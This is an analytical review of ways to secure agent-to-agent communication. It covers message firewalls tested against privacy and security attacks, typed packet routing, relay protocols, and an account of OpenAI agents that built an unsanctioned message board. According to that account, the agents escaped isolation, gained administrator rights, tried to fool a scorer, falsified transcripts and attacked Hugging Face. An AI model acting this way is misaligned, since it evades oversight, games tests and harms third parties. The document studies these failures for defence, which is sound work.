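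The firewall must also cover every source the assistant can reach, because reducing the data in one place does not protect a file the assistant can still open elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) found that web agents with too little information for a task may turn to more sensitive sources that they have no permission to use.

### Rules from sample conversations

A language model derives the rules for both firewalls from sample conversations. For the converter, it lists the kinds of information that agents exchange in harmless conversations, with the permitted values for each. For the abstraction rules, it compares harmless conversations with ones in which the outside agent tries to obtain private data. It then writes rules that allow the information the agents needed in the harmless conversations and block what the attackers wanted. A person can review the result, for instance to remove a field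 that would let outsiders ask for any personal detail.

The rules depend on the task. For example, they may allow a user's allergy to be shared with a travel agent but not with an estate agent. Within a task, a few examples seem to be enough to derive the rules. Abdelnabi and colleagues derived their travel rules from two of four invented users. With GPT-5, 6.4% of privacy attacks succeeded against those two users and 9.1% against the other two, compared with 88.5% without firewalls. They also derived one set of rules from a single user and another from a quarter of the original conversations. With either set, at most one of 12 privacy attacks and one of 12 security attacks succeeded, though 12 attacks of each kind are too few to detect a small difference.

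Sample conversations show what people and assistants shared, which may be more than the people would approve of on reflection. A company that bases its firewall's rules on old purchasing emails could therefore end up with a firewall that lets through information its staff should not have shared.

### Results on 864 attacks

The main evaluation used *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark of conversations between agents. Two of its three authors also worked on the firewalls. In each conversation, an assistant with access to an invented user's data, email and calendar deals with an outside agent that provides a real service but has a hostile aim. In privacy attacks, the outside agent tries to obtain data the task does not require. In security attacks, it tries to make the assistant override the user's preferences, act without permission or delete existing plans. The 864 attacks cover travel, real estate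 and insurance.

A language model judged whether each attack succeeded. It also measured coverage, the share of the required parts of the task that appeared in the final plan. Each cell below gives the result without firewalls, then with them, averaged over the three fields:

| Assistant's model | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks | Coverage during privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
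| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9%, 16.8% | 10.7%, 4.2% | 96.3%, 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9%, 10.2% | 23.9%, 1.0% | 82.8%, 92.9% |
| GPT-5 | 84.7%, 10.2% | 60.4%, 3.4% | 96.6%, 91.5% |

The firewalls greatly reduced successful privacy attacks for every model. The improvement in security for Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain because the margins of error overlap. The judge rated the plans slightly higher with firewalls for all three models. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the firewalls preserve or improve usefulness, but GPT-5's coverage fell by five percentage points, more than the margin of error. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took part in the travel tests, where 8% to 10% of privacy attacks succeeded despite the firewalls.

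Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the two firewalls with an adapted version of the design in *AirGapAgent* (2024), which either passes a piece of data whole or blocks it. *AirGapAgent* reported scores of about 90% for both privacy and usefulness in its own tests. On the travel attacks, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against the adapted design, compared with 5.5% against the firewalls. The hardest data to protect was information the task needed in some form. A filter that can't shorten an address, for example, has to release all of it or none. Attacks on such data succeeded 76.2% of the time against the adapted design and still 23.8% against the firewalls.

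The comparison probably overstates the newer system's advantage. It used the same two invented users that the rules came from. Only the newer system converted incoming messages, so the gap doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from making data less precise.

The simulated attackers were also not very persistent, because the benchmark told the outside agent to stop trying after a few turns if the assistant resisted. *Indirect Prompt Injections* tested a simpler pair of firewalls, placed between an agent and its tools, on four public benchmarks and reports attack success rates that were either 0% or the lowest of any method. Its title raises the question of whether the field needs stronger benchmarks, which also applies to the benchmark with the simulated attackers.

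### Offers the user does not need

Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every attack that still succeeded. In most of the privacy failures, the assistant shared the right kind of information in too much detail, such as an exact sum where a range would have been enough. In others, a permitted field contained free text with details that the rules did not cover. None of the privacy failures came from an outside agent defeating the program that checks the fields.

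In about three-quarters of the security failures, mostly in insurance, the outside agent proposed real products that the user did not need, and the assistant accepted them. The offers were in the right format, and the firewall could not distinguish suitable products from unsuitable ones. In the remaining quarter, the assistant made the mistake without influence from the outside agent. For example, it emailed a manager details of a holiday when the user had only asked it to say they would be away.

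The first version had a third firewall for this problem, which checked the assistant's decisions. It compared each answer with rules drawn from earlier simulations, such as preferring cheaper options, and generated a new answer if it found a violation. In tests with GPT-4o, a travel agent tried to sell the assistant extras that fitted the budget but left too little money for the activities the user wanted. An assistant with only instructions to follow its plan bought an average of 1.35 extra packages. This fell to 0.85 with the data and decision firewalls, and to 0.40 when a converter and a broader set of rules were added. Without any firewalls, the assistant bought an average of 0.18 from an honest travel agent. The decision check therefore helped, but the latest version leaves such choices to the assistant.

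### Room to negotiate

When every field has a fixed set of options, a format allows a limited number of messages. An order form with three finishes, five quantities and ten delivery weeks allows 3 × 5 × 10 = 150. None of them contains an instruction to the purchasing agent or proposes a split delivery. Adding a yes-or-no field for split delivery raises the total to 300, and the buyer has to add a field for every other term that either side might want to negotiate. A notes field would allow all of these terms, but it would bring back the problem that the early typed-message systems avoided.

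Travel, real estate and insurance suit this approach because most offers consist of known items, prices and dates. Agents that write software together or solve an unfamiliar problem have to exchange explanations. The converter can replace a hotel's name with a label without much loss, but replacing an explanation with a label would remove the information the receiving agent needs.

The results on usefulness don't settle how much this matters in a negotiation. ConVerse rates whether a plan is complete and fits the user's preferences, so it might not detect a better deal that the format ruled out. A buyer could widen the format by adding to the samples some conversations with legitimate offers of split delivery. The buyer could also have the firewall flag any message it cuts text from, so that a person can read the original if the talks stall.

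### Typed packets in VST

Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, focus more on who receives a message than on what it contains. Their agents search for trading signals, formulas meant to predict share returns. Two agents propose signals and ways of testing them, six evaluators criticise the results, and a report agent turns the criticism into advice for the next round. Each round is slow, so another agent forecasts the advice from several future rounds, which lets the system skip some of them. The evaluators must not see these forecasts, because they might start to agree with the forecasts instead of judging the results.

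Each message travels as a packet with three parts. The envelope lists the sender, exactly one receiver, the packet's place in the sequence and the roles that may see it. The body holds the content. The provenance record identifies the source file and the log of the agent that produced the message. It also shows whether the message is a forecast and whether the system later accepted or discarded the work based on it. If two agents need the same information, the system creates two packets. A gateway checks each packet before storing it and rejects any forecast addressed to an evaluator.

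The body of a typed packet may still contain free text, such as the report agent's advice. VST can therefore stop advice from reaching the wrong agent, but it does not protect the intended recipient from misleading advice. The Language Converter would delete most of that text.

Li and colleagues tested the format by running the system once with typed records as the forecasting agent's input and once with the same information as free text. In both runs, about 97.5% of the attempts to skip rounds passed the system's checks. Typed records did not improve the signals either. On later data, the 100 signals that each run had ranked highest during development had a median Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.27 with typed records and 0.86 with free text. Li and colleagues accept that the format did not improve accuracy. They value it because the system can check where each packet is going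 and people can reconstruct each decision from the record. They infer these benefits from the design and did not test them, for instance by trying to send a forbidden packet to an evaluator.

The financial results are weak evidence for the message format. VST was tested on shares in the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies. It was the only one of eight methods whose signals had a positive median return on data held back from the search. That return was 5.9% a year before trading costs, and the median signal still did worse than the index. Li and colleagues completed only one full run of their system, on one market, and did not separate the effect of skipping rounds from that of the search system they built on.

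The study also provides little evidence about agents from different companies. All of VST's agents belong to one operator and work towards the same goal. The rule that each packet has one receiver would work equally well for purchase orders, but the evaluation doesn't include a supplier with a reason to mislead the buyer.

### False values in valid fields

Even among cooperative agents, a correct format did not guarantee good content. VST discarded the results of 33 attempts to skip rounds, even though all 33 had passed the format and consistency checks. It rejected six because of the evaluators' warnings and the other 27 because of tests against market data.

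A supplier can also enter a delivery date it knows it will miss. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not design their system to stop such false data. They note that the converter could make a false offer more convincing, because it removes wording that might have made the assistant suspicious. As a partial remedy, they suggest comparing values with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night. Otherwise the buyer relies on existing market protections, including contracts, legal liability and the supplier's reputation.

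False information can spread from one agent to others, as it did in the tests by Xie and colleagues. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes how compromised agents can exploit this to influence a group's decisions. Agents may also hide meaning in text that the rules permit.

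## Servers that relay messages between organisations

A company can install a gateway or a firewall on its own, but a relay between two companies works only if both follow the same rules for finding each other's agents, deciding when a message counts as received, and checking later who sent it. Two recent designs divide this work differently. In the Agent Transfer Protocol (ATP), published in October 2026, each company has a server and every message passes through both. In SAGA, a central service called the Provider decides which agents may contact each other, and the agents then exchange messages directly.

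### An ATP message from start to finish

ATP gives the purchasing agent an address, such as purchasing@buyer.example, that stays the same when the company restarts the agent or moves it to another machine. The agent might, for example, ask sales@supplier.example for the price of 400 brackets.

The purchasing agent logs in to the buyer's server with credentials that the buyer issued and submits the message. The server signs the whole envelope, which contains the sender, recipient, time, message type, a number used only once, and the content. Changing the quantity or redirecting the request to another supplier would therefore invalidate the signature. The signing key belongs to the buyer's domain and stays on the server, so the agent never holds it.

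The buyer's server finds the supplier's server through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. The supplier's server fetches the buyer's public key from the same directory and uses it to verify the message's signature. It also requires the key's domain to match the sender's. Otherwise, an attacker could write "purchasing@buyer.example" in the envelope and sign it with a valid key for a different domain. The server rejects messages that are more than five minutes old or dated more than a minute in the future, as well as any it has already accepted.

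If the message passes, the supplier's server stores it in the sales agent's inbox and only then confirms receipt. The buyer's server has to keep the message and retry until the confirmation arrives. After that, the supplier's server is responsible for keeping the message until the sales agent collects it or the inbox's retention period ends. When the sales agent collects the message, it can verify the signature again, provided the buyer's old public key is still available and trusted.

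*Agent Transfer Protocol* takes most of this from email. Mail servers also find each other through DNS, pass on responsibility for a message and hold it for a recipient who is offline. The domain signature follows DKIM, the method mail domains use to sign the messages they send. The main difference is that a mail server usually retries for days, while an ATP server stops when a message is almost five minutes old, because the receiving server would soon reject it as out of date. The purchasing agent may never learn of the failure, since its server returns an undelivered message only if the agent requested an acknowledgement. The agent should therefore request one for every order.

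### Ten trips and an outage

*Agent Transfer Protocol* reports a test with three language-model agents, one each for a travel service, an airline and a hotel. The travel agent booked a flight and went offline, and the airline sent a notice that the flight had changed. About six minutes later, the travel agent came back online, read the notice, updated the itinerary and booked a hotel room for the new date. In half the ten runs, the agent came back in a new container with a new network address but kept its credentials and its place in the inbox.

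All ten runs succeeded. The researchers had debugged the agents' instructions beforehand, and a system that fails one time in four would still complete ten runs in a row about 6% of the time. The test therefore shows that the design can work, but not how reliably.

The two servers add little delay. The median message took about 3.5 milliseconds, 2.7 milliseconds more than over a direct HTTPS connection, the web's standard encrypted connection. The test conditions were favourable, because everything ran on one machine with connections already open, stored DNS answers and a database held in memory. With the database on a disk shared with other users, the median hardly changed, but the slowest 1% of messages took on the order of seconds.

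The researchers also sent eight kinds of forged or invalid message, three times each. These included messages with altered contents, a signature made with another domain's key, a replayed message and a timestamp in the future. The receiving server refused all 24. Each message broke a rule that the server was written to enforce, so the test checked whether the software enforces its rules but could not reveal gaps in them.

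In the test most useful to an operator, the researchers made the receiving server refuse connections for 30, 240 or 270 seconds while the sender produced a message every five seconds. Every message arrived after the two shorter outages, but three or four expired in each 270-second run because of the retry schedule. The sending server waits one second before its first retry and doubles the wait each time, so it makes attempts when a message is about 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 seconds old. The next attempt would come at 511 seconds, long after the message expires. A message sent at the start of a 270-second outage therefore had its last attempt about 15 seconds before the server recovered.

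By the same arithmetic, if an outage lasted an hour, every request that the buyer sent in the first 55 minutes would expire. To survive such an outage, an operator needs another queue, or an agent that notices the failure and sends a new message.

These tests can't show how ATP would perform between companies on the open internet. The measurements of delay, security and outages came from one machine with one clock, so they did not include long distances, lost packets, DNS failures or clocks that disagree. Clock differences matter because a sender whose clock ran two minutes fast would have every message refused. The heaviest load in the delay test was 20 messages a second. The researchers also used their own software for every domain and never changed a signing key, whereas companies would use different software and replace their keys from time to time.

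### Permission from SAGA's Provider

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) keeps the central service, called the Provider, out of the conversation so that it does not become a bottleneck. A person registers with the Provider, which checks their identity through an outside service. They can then register agents and write a contact policy for each one, which sets who may contact the agent and how many times.

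The supplier might set one rule that allows two contacts from any agent at the buyer's company and another that allows ten from any purchasing agent there. A purchasing agent matches both rules, and the Provider applies the more specific one, so the agent gets ten. An agent that matches no rule is allowed no contacts.

When the purchasing agent asks to contact the sales agent, the Provider checks the policy and subtracts one from the budget. It then sends the purchasing agent the sales agent's network address and a one-time key, which the two agents use to compute a shared secret. The sales agent issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The purchasing agent sends its requests directly to the sales agent, not through the Provider, and attaches the token to each one for the sales agent to check. If each token covers ten requests, the budget of ten contacts allows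 at most 100 requests.

A token that covers more requests saves time but is more dangerous in the wrong hands. For m requests and Q requests per token, SAGA adds a total delay of about

(R + 7 ms) × ⌈m/Q⌉

where R is the time for a round trip to the Provider, 7 milliseconds is the measured time for the cryptography, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds and ten requests per token, 100 requests need ten visits to the Provider, which adds about 16 milliseconds per request. With 50 requests per token, the extra delay falls to about 3 milliseconds, but an attacker who takes over the purchasing agent could send 50 requests before needing the Provider again.

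Syros and colleagues estimated SAGA's overhead for two agents in Asia and Europe with a Provider in the western United States. It added 0.165 seconds to tasks that otherwise took between 28 seconds and six minutes, or at most 0.6%. They took the network delays from samples of internet traffic rather than running agents in those places. The language models took most of the time, so even a much slower protocol would hardly have changed the total.

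In tests with eight kinds of misbehaving agent, SAGA blocked seven, including impostors, agents using another agent's token and agents outside the contact policy. The eighth held a valid token, which SAGA accepted until it expired or its permitted uses ran out. These limits reduce the damage from a compromised agent but do not prevent it. SAGA also does not control the content of permitted messages, and the conference slides on *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal. The slides report a capacity of about 270 million agents, which is possible because agents contact the Provider only when they need a new token.

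SAGA assumes that every agent has a public internet address and can answer when another agent contacts it. ATP suits agents that are not always running or are behind a company firewall, because each agent can connect to its own server later and collect its messages. SAGA provides a contact policy that the companies on both sides can rely on, while ATP leaves this policy to each company's server and software.

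SAGA also depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) showed that a compromised Provider could bypass the contact policies, extract private data and admit agents that nobody can trace to a person. The paper's strongest defence requires several servers to agree on each decision, which reduces the system's capacity for common requests to about 1% of the original. Monitoring the Provider's logs preserves about 95% of that capacity, and sending test requests to check its answers preserves about 85%. These two methods detect misbehaviour but don't prevent it, so some may take effect before it is discovered.

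The related system *MAGIQ* allows finer limits. Besides the contact policies and session allowances described earlier, an owner can set budgets for messages and time. If the buyer allows its agent 30 messages in a session and the supplier allows 20, the lower limit applies. MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain. The agent computes a chain of fixed length and its owner signs the last hash. Each message then reveals the preceding hash in the chain, working backwards from the signed one. The recipient can check each value by hashing it once, and the agent can't send more messages once it has no hashes left to reveal.

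MAGIQ can also divide one budget among several conversations. A purchasing agent that asks five suppliers for quotes could have 100 messages in total and assign 20 to each supplier. This would stop two agents from exchanging messages all night at their owners' expense. It would not keep the buyer's nine-euro limit secret, because a single message is enough to reveal it.

### What an auditor can find out

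The two designs leave evidence in different places:

| Question | ATP | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent? | The company whose domain signed the message | A person whose identity the Provider checked |
| Which agents made contact? | Both companies' servers can record it | The Provider can record each key it issues |
| How many messages followed, and when? | Both servers can record it | Only the agents or their owners can record it |
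| What did the messages say? | Both servers can record it unless the agents encrypt the content | Only the agents or their owners can record it |
| Where can someone stop a message? | At either server | At either agent; the Provider can refuse only new contacts |

Neither design produces a complete audit log by itself. An ATP inbox keeps messages only for a period the company sets, so an operator who wants a lasting record has to copy them elsewhere. ATP also doesn't specify a content check, although a company could add one to its server.

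In the dispute over stainless steel, ATP would give the supplier better evidence than two ordinary A2A logs. The supplier could keep the buyer's signed message as proof that the buyer's domain had sent the word "stainless". The signature also covers the message's timestamp, and the supplier's server refuses old or future timestamps, so the buyer could not have misdated the message by more than a few minutes.

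The buyer's evidence is weaker because the supplier's server confirms receipt with an ordinary web status code, and the buyer could have invented its record of that code. A signed receipt would fix this. Under SAGA, the encrypted connection protects messages in transit but does not sign them, so each company again has only its own log as evidence. MAGIQ was designed to fill this gap by tying each message to the agent that sent it and to that agent's owner.

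### The conflict between encryption and inspection

Whoever operates an ATP server can read its agents' inboxes and sign messages in their names. An administrator at the buyer could write an order as the purchasing agent, and it would pass all the supplier's checks. The signature shows that the order came from the buyer's domain, but not that the agent wrote it or that anyone approved it.

This may be enough for the supplier, since it is dealing with the company, not one of its programs. The buyer has more reason to worry if it pays a hosting provider to run its server, which ATP allows, because the provider could then place orders in the buyer's name.

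The agents can protect themselves by encrypting the content of their messages for each other and adding their own signatures. With this end-to-end encryption, the servers can no longer check the content, but they can still enforce rules on who may contact whom. The encryption protects honest companies from a prying operator, and it also stops a careful operator from seeing what a misbehaving agent sends.

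A company can still check the content of messages if it does so where the text is readable. The buyer's gateway could inspect and then encrypt each outgoing message, and the supplier's gateway could decrypt and inspect it before the sales agent reads it. A hosting provider couldn't read the messages it relays. This arrangement seems best for most companies, though it doesn't protect them from their own administrators. If only the agents hold the keys, the checks have to run beside the agents, where a compromised agent has a better chance of bypassing them. SAGA has this problem because its encrypted connections go from agent to agent.

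Encryption hinders an audit less than it hinders prevention, because an investigator can decrypt the stored messages months later if the companies keep their keys.

### Records of a binding deal

An auditor who can read every message between a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent may still be unable to tell whether the buyer has committed to a purchase. The buyer's compliance check may have covered only an earlier offer, or the supplier may have sold its stock to someone else before the agents agreed on a price. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) proposes a shared record that connects the agreed terms to the compliance check and the supplier's stock.

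In the Talea system, every offer and acceptance is a signed record. An acceptance cites a hash of the exact offer, so nobody can present an approval of €8.50 per bracket as an approval of €8.90. The records use the AT Protocol, which was built for social networks such as Bluesky and is unrelated to ATP.

Under the proposed rules, a buyer's gateway must reserve the money before it publishes an acceptance. If B is the budget, C the money already committed, R the money reserved for open deals and E the highest possible cost of the new offer, the gateway accepts only if

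C + R + E ≤ B.

Eberhardt and Habiba give the example of an airline that needs 300 hotel rooms after a disrupted flight and has 200,000 UAE dirhams to spend. Deals with two hotels reserve 72,000 and 58,000 dirhams. That leaves 70,000 dirhams, enough for a third deal at 52,000.

Each hotel's gateway then either confirms the deal and allocates the rooms, or closes the offer. If the airline hears nothing, it keeps the money reserved, because the hotel's confirmation may just be late. A workflow faces the same uncertainty when an order times out. Keeping the money reserved prevents the airline from promising it twice, but a hotel that never answers could tie up the funds indefinitely.

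The three hotels compete, so none of them may see another's prices or learn how many rooms the airline still needs. Each hotel therefore sees only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline has the private record that links all three. Signed messages between pairs of companies, with good logs, would give each hotel the same evidence. A finance officer or auditor who joins the airline's side later might still find it easier to reconstruct a decision from Talea's records, but Eberhardt and Habiba did not measure this. They also did not examine companies that cooperate on a deal and are willing to share its record.

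Negotiation can reveal private information even when a gateway controls every field. In the example, the airline offers the first hotel 560 dirhams per room because a competitor has asked for 580. The number is valid and contains no forbidden text, but it depends on the competitor's confidential offer. Eberhardt and Habiba suggest limiting how much such a number may reveal, or replacing the bargaining with sealed bids under rules announced in advance, but Talea includes neither measure.

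So far, only the messaging part of Talea exists. In a test system run by a single operator, it publishes records, passes requests to agents over A2A and publishes their answers. Eberhardt and Habiba report that a restarted weather agent used the stored conversation to answer a follow-up question. The gateways, reservations and controls on disclosure are proposals. In a small computer model of two deals, no overspending occurred under the proposed rules, but it did occur once the researchers removed the budget check.

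The test system's signatures are not ready for business use either. The component that publishes replies does not check whether a caller is allowed to use the identity it requests. If an agent's credentials are missing, the component can publish the reply under its own account, so a valid signature may not identify the agent that accepted an offer.

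## The message board OpenAI's agents built in 2026

An intermediary can check only the messages that agents send through it. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged messages through a server the company had installed for another purpose. In July, about 700 of them used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account of what the agents wrote to each other. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two independent research organisations.

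OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a closed-off software environment. Agents often need to install software packages, and OpenAI did not want them to download packages straight from the internet, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a server that fetches and stores packages. Artifactory was an intermediary between the agents and the internet, but nobody had planned for it to carry messages between agents. OpenAI explains in a separate post that it meant most agents in training and testing to stay isolated from one another, and that it let agents delegate work and communicate in only a fraction of cases. Yet many of the isolated agents could reach the same server, and the access they needed to install packages also let them leave text there for others to find.

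To prevent such a channel, or at least shut it down quickly, an operator needs to isolate the agents, trace each action to the agent that took it, recognise warning signs, and report them to someone who can stop the work. OpenAI failed at each of these, on different dates.

### Sixty-eight days

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not get. It guessed that an agent in another container might have the file and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. Isolation failed without a break-in because the agents used access that OpenAI had given them. A reference monitor must check every exchange, but these went unchecked because package requests did not count as exchanges between agents.

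OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for Artifactory, so no one could tell from a login which agent had written a note. With separate credentials, the server's log could have shown one agent leaving a file and others, working on unrelated tasks, opening it. That pattern would have been a clue even to someone who never read the notes.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team concluded or whom it told, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and its significance in early July.

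On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on this decision.

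The alert and the tracing had worked, but responders failed to recognize how serious the finding was, and so failed to escalate it. The mistake is easier to understand in a test where agents are supposed to attack software, because scanning a network may look like part of the exercise. Messages between agents that should have been isolated were harder to explain that way. The agents had also gained administrator rights on the server the day before, which responders did not discover until July.

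Heavy use by the agents brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of the break-in and took the server offline. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the paths the agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. It then set up a new server without the old messages, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These repairs dealt with the compromised server, but a message board was still possible. Responders had identified the board ten days before the evaluations resumed, but the leaders in charge did not know about it when it mattered. Removing the shared credential also did not give each agent its own identity, because agents could still use parts of the new server without logging in.

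A new board appeared on 8 July. Isolation had failed again because agents could still leave text where others would find it. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of these agents while the first board existed. Wiping the server deleted the messages but not anything the model had learned from using them.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face locked the agents out. It disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff finally recognised and escalated the problem on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. Another security alert had led them to the evaluation, and about five and a half hours later they began to stop the runs. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face and disabled 311 storage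 areas that the agents had used for the board.

### 1,200 agents on one board

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in the July runs. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the new board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Many of the agents looked for help because their task could not be solved as intended. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to pass the test without solving the task.

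The agents soon worked out what answers the test expected, but they believed an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not turned on any such check. The agents devoted most of their joint effort to trying to fool this scorer, and some came to hope that private data at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. After another discovery early the next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that decided not to participate at all.

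The board's effect on the agents' abilities is harder to measure than its traffic. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and some coordination may have distracted them more than it helped.

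The board had no operator, so the agents performed several functions of an intermediary themselves. They chose names, set up mailboxes and handed out assignments. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign messages so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents had published keys by the end of 13 July, and they sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

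The agents also used holds and vetoes, with uneven results. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent and dropped the idea after another agent objected. Another agent allowed about forty seconds for objections to a riskier proposal and went ahead when none arrived. Such a short wait creates a record of consultation but gives no one a real chance to stop the action.

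No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that briefly considered it. Some dismissed the idea because reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. An operator could solve the second problem by giving every agent an approved reporting channel. Most of these agents were helping each other cheat, however, so they might not have used it.

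### Six days on site

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The choice of model was awkward because it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents were also unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look better than it was.

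The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out further errors or deliberate deception by the analysis agents. The message count is more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers or the findings on motives, because it comes mainly from pattern matching on the board's own data. The figure of 700 depends on a model's judgement of what each agent was doing, and the findings on motives depend even more on the model's judgement.

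On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages from the board and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, selected by searching for any contact with the board. With this set, the investigators could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 sampled messages.

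This method is useful for any audit of agents. An auditor cannot find the gaps in a collection of transcripts by reading it alone, but can take items from a second record and check whether the transcripts account for them.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as only 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the investigators could examine in practice. The investigation did not cover the training runs in May, OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the account of what responders knew and decided on 27 June rests on OpenAI's own report.

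OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cases marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their editorial decisions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong argued that investigators should have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Such an investigation would take more than six days, and METR itself expects a full inquiry into the causes of an incident like this to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

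### Transcripts that agents could alter

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified. The cases they found were small tests, but they acknowledge that more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice. They did not learn that any of these tests had succeeded until their third visit, when they had the fuller set of transcripts.

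OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors and the investigators received different records, or if OpenAI and the investigators observed different attempts, but neither report resolves the question.

The falsified passages are few but important to an operator. If software inside the agent's environment supplies a log's entries, the log is no more trustworthy than that environment, even if a hash chain protects the entries afterwards.

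A second record helps only if the agents cannot reach it. The investigators used the board's data to check the transcripts, but by 13 July agents had gained administrator rights on the server where it was stored. OpenAI copied the data on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in a way that mattered, though they could not rule it out.

### OpenAI's explanation

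OpenAI does not consider communication between agents inherently a problem. It trains its leading models to work together through an official tool that lets an agent start helpers, divide up a task and exchange results. On Artifactory, agents with unrelated tasks communicated through a channel that nobody had provided for them. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from training with the official tool, where cooperation is useful.

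The training data give this explanation some support. OpenAI searched the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant. More serious forms, such as sharing data that an agent was not supposed to pass on, rose sharply, which a count of incidents alone would have missed. However, the explanation is still OpenAI's own, because the investigators' scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

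If the explanation is right, banning all communication would be a crude remedy, and it might not work if agents share any service that stores what they write. An official channel is easier to supervise, but agents can still use others, so the operator also has to restrict what they can write elsewhere.

OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. It had left them out of these tests to measure what the models could do without restrictions. The claim rests on three pieces of evidence of differing strength.

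OpenAI's filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the models' answers in the high-risk evaluation. This is only weak evidence in the filters' favour, because the test asked for such work, and flagging it does not show that they can distinguish the assigned exercise from an attack on another company. The filters might well have prevented the attack, but by blocking the test itself.

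In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's coding product reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task by more than 99%. This suggests that the test conditions contributed a great deal to the behavior. The experiments did not measure whether an agent would join a message board that already had hundreds of members.

The strongest evidence concerns automatic review, in which a second model examines risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI ran the reviewer on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The reviewer could then have blocked them or asked a user to confirm. But OpenAI calls this result preliminary, and an attack by hundreds of agents may succeed even if the reviewer misses only a few actions. The published results don't show how soon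 the reviewer would have detected the messages that led to the dangerous actions.

Wijk and colleagues did not evaluate these safeguards, but they think the cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

### Pausing by default

As of late August, OpenAI's planned changes included running agents doing high-risk work in separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI had removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and was isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI has not yet said publicly whether agents will still share services they can write to. Blocking internet access alone would not stop agents from communicating through such services.

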